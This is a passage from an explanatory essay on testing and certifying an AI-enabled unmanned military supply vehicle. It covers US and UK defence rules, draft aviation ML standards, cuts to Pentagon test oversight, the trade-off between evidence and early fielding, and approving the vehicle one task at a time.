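Even a careful acceptance decision leaves a problem of fairness, because the acquisition executive accepts a risk that falls on other people, such as a soldier sleeping beside the track or a farmer whose field the vehicle crosses. The users' representative speaks for soldiers in general, but nobody in the process represents the farmer.

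### Rules that bind

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the binding US document most relevant to the supply vehicle. It sets procedures for operational testing, in which testers judge whether a system works in realistic military use. It applies throughout the department to autonomous and AI-enabled systems, whether or not they carry weapons.

It requires a plan for four sets of data. Developers train a network on the first and adjust it using the second. Developers and testers share the third, so that both measure the finished network in the same way. Testers keep the fourth set independent by never showing it to the developers, and it has to contain both familiar examples and examples unlike the training data. For the supply vehicle, it might include recordings of the meadow in November. If the testers revealed which recordings the network got wrong, the developers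 could train on them, and a good score on the next version would prove little.

Testers must also examine the network inside the complete system and consider the effects of compressing the network to fit another computer. Testing has to keep up with updates and continue after the system enters service.

The manual's wording leaves some freedom. It lists evaluation of the network under adversarial attack among the things that tests of the model "may include", although elsewhere it gives robustness to such inputs as an example of what testers should measure. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types, because test procedures for them are not yet mature. It therefore excludes a motion planner trained by reinforcement learning, which is among the hardest components to assure. It is less clear whether the manual covers a terrain network that learned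 its costs through inverse reinforcement learning.

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is better known but narrower. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that people operate remotely, but not unarmed platforms. The supply vehicle carries ammunition only as cargo, so the directive does not apply to it. It would apply if the army mounted a remotely operated machine gun on the roof, even if the route planner were unchanged.

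The Department of Defense's directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The department also requires a new review if the algorithms, the environment or the expected countermeasures change substantially. After a month of retraining, for example, someone has to decide whether the system has changed enough to need a new review.

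A weapon's category can also depend on the instructions given to its operators. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons that can run fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how people use them. If commanders lift the restriction, tests that relied on an operator's approval no longer cover how the weapon operates.

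According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Tan still described the update as pending in late July, and no revised text appears to have been published by early December. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. That change would not by itself bring an unarmed supply vehicle under the directive. A Senate panel has approved separate rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

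In Britain, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, has applied across the Ministry of Defence since November 2024. Its first part is a directive, which the ministry's staff must follow. It covers AI in general, not only weapons, and requires each major part of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for AI. A separate British standard, Def Stan 00-056, requires a contractor to supply a safety case if the contract includes the standard. A company selling the supply vehicle to Britain could therefore have to write the kind of argument that American guidance only recommends.

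### Advice and unfinished standards

The Department of Defense published a guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and a companion on autonomous systems in September. The September guidebook recommends assurance cases, runtime assurance and certification by task, but it states that it "is not a directive", so programme managers do not have to follow it. A contract can still require the supplier to follow its recommendations.

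Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined what happens when so much of the guidance is separate from the main rules. They took two hypothetical programmes, one for AI and one for conventional software, through the planning steps the Pentagon requires for buying software, and checked at each step whether the rules made clear what the programme office should do.

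The rules worked well for dividing software into modules and for general cybersecurity. They gave weak or no guidance on managing training data, tracing a model's history, deciding when to retrain it, and noticing when its performance declines. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but each programme office had to find and interpret them. For the supply vehicle, one office might order new tests after every retraining, while another might order them once a year.

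Lugo and Davis's list of principal documents, compiled in November 2025, does not include Manual 5000.101, which requires a plan for training and test data. The gaps may therefore be smaller for programmes that the manual covers. Lugo and Davis also worked from invented programmes, so they did not measure how often real offices make mistakes. They recommend adding the AI-specific checks to the documents that every programme must already produce.

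Civil aviation does not yet have a finished standard for machine learning that the military could adopt. Its established software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, which they cannot do for the individual numbers inside a neural network. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been writing a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in 2025. The planned first edition covers networks that finish learning before they enter service and concentrates on supervised learning, so it leaves out trained policies like those that flew the X-62A. A military buyer could still draw good practice from the draft, but a supplier's claim to "follow ARP6983" would mean little unless the supplier specified which draft.

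### Fewer people to check the tests

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether the armed services have tested major systems properly. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He also ended its contractor support and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes adequately.

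The office's legal duties remained, so the clearest effect is that fewer people have to carry them out. The services' own test agencies still plan and run the tests. The director's office reviews whether those tests were demanding enough, and under Manual 5000.101 it also approves exceptions for the systems it oversees. That work takes specialists, who would have to notice, for example, that the supply vehicle's 299 test missions covered only ten routes.

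No accident appears to have been publicly traced to the cuts, but this is weak evidence that they did no harm, because a weakness that a reviewer misses may not show up until the vehicle meets an enemy.

### Evidence first or early use

*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues for establishing rigorous ways to assure these systems now. Errors cost least to correct early in development, so CNAS wants operators to work with developers from the start and testers to have common, validated simulators. It also wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose which parts use AI, so that testers do not miss any "hidden AI". An army that fields a system before assuring it may discover a hidden AI component only when it fails, with hundreds of vehicles already in service.

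Those who favour speed argue that delay also harms people. When Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he said that "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two days earlier he had signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Officials are to give interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk.

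Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected version of the memorandum appeared in November. The memorandum concerns counter-drone systems, so it does not authorize shortening the supply vehicle's tests, but it does make the argument about delay part of official policy.

Suppose crewed trucks make 60 supply trips a month, and one trip in 200 kills a soldier. To show with 95% confidence that an unmanned vehicle kills people less often, testers need 598 missions without a death. At 60 missions a month, this takes about ten months, during which the trucks make 600 trips and about three soldiers die. If the vehicle is as safe as its makers believe, using it at once would have prevented most of those deaths. If it kills someone on one trip in 50, using it at once would have caused about 12 deaths in the same period instead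 of three.

The choice therefore depends on what the officer has good reason to believe before the missions are complete, which an assurance case can help establish. Brake tests and a fixed speed limit may justify confidence that the vehicle will rarely kill anyone, long before it has completed enough missions to show this. It also matters who would die, since truck drivers are soldiers on dangerous duty, while the unmanned vehicle might kill a civilian.

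The US combat-drone programme resumed flying the YFQ-42A about a month after its crash in April 2026. In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Col. Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force officer responsible for fighters and advanced aircraft, said the response to the crash supported the decision to accept "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", and that this approach allowed the programme to speed up towards fielding. In the week of the crash, an experimental unit kept using the programme's other design, the YFQ-44A, to try out ways of operating such aircraft.

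Others have continued to move quickly. *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force intends to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by 1 December, less than eight months after the crash, a YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target.

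Helfrich was referring to a test crash in which nobody was hurt. His argument supports hard tests that may wreck aircraft, and CNAS largely agrees. It wants test-safety rules to reflect the different risks that crewed and uncrewed systems pose to human life, which could speed up testing. Neither position supports using an untested aircraft in combat.

Trading one risk for the other also works only if the tests can reveal the fault. Test flights in the Mojave Desert revealed that an autopilot miscalculated weight, but they would not reveal that software fails under jamming unless the testers used jamming. If a programme shortens its tests to meet a fielding date, the faults it misses become operational risk again.

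The army can learn things from early use that it cannot learn from testing on a range, such as how soldiers actually load the vehicle or what they do when it stops. But it learns only if somebody records the failures, and Ukraine's experience shows how easily those records go missing. The opponent may also learn about the system by capturing an early vehicle before the main fleet arrives.

### Certifying one task at a time

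A middle course is to approve the vehicle for one task at a time, much as a driver can hold a licence for a car but not for a lorry. Each certificate would name the task, the conditions and the software version. The supply vehicle might progress like this:

| Task | Conditions | Main evidence still missing for the next task |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle inside a fenced depot | Daylight, marked lanes, operator in sight | Detection of people outside marked lanes |
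| Deliver along a surveyed track | Dry ground, working radio link | Behaviour when satellite and radio signals fail |
| Deliver along the same track under jamming | Dry ground, operator may be unreachable | Detection of soft ground and hidden ditches |
| Cross unsurveyed country | Stated limits on slope and grass | None; this is the full task |

Soldiers get a useful vehicle at the first step. The depot trips provide evidence about brakes, batteries and software crashes, but almost none about how the vehicle handles bogs.

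The main difficulty is the number of tests. Four tasks, each approved separately by day and by night, need eight sets of 299 missions. Assurance cases can reduce this number by sharing sub-claims. The same brake tests serve every task with the same load, surface and speed, so testers can concentrate on what is new. But retraining the terrain network could suspend every certificate that relies on it.

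An army could borrow time-limited approval from the counter-drone memorandum. Suppose 299 successful missions have ruled out a failure rate of 1 in 100, and the certificate expires after 30 operational trips. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 100, there would be a 26% chance of at least one failure in those trips. The limit caps how many trips the army makes before someone has to examine the records and decide again, though it does not make any single trip safer.

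A vehicle can also leave the conditions its certificate covers by accident. Rain can start halfway along a track approved only for dry ground, and the radio can fail on a trip approved only with a working link. The vehicle has to cope when this happens, so even a certificate for dry ground requires some evidence about wet ground. A commander may also send the vehicle outside the approved conditions on purpose. The certificate cannot prevent that, but it can show the commander which evidence is missing and make clear who made the decision.
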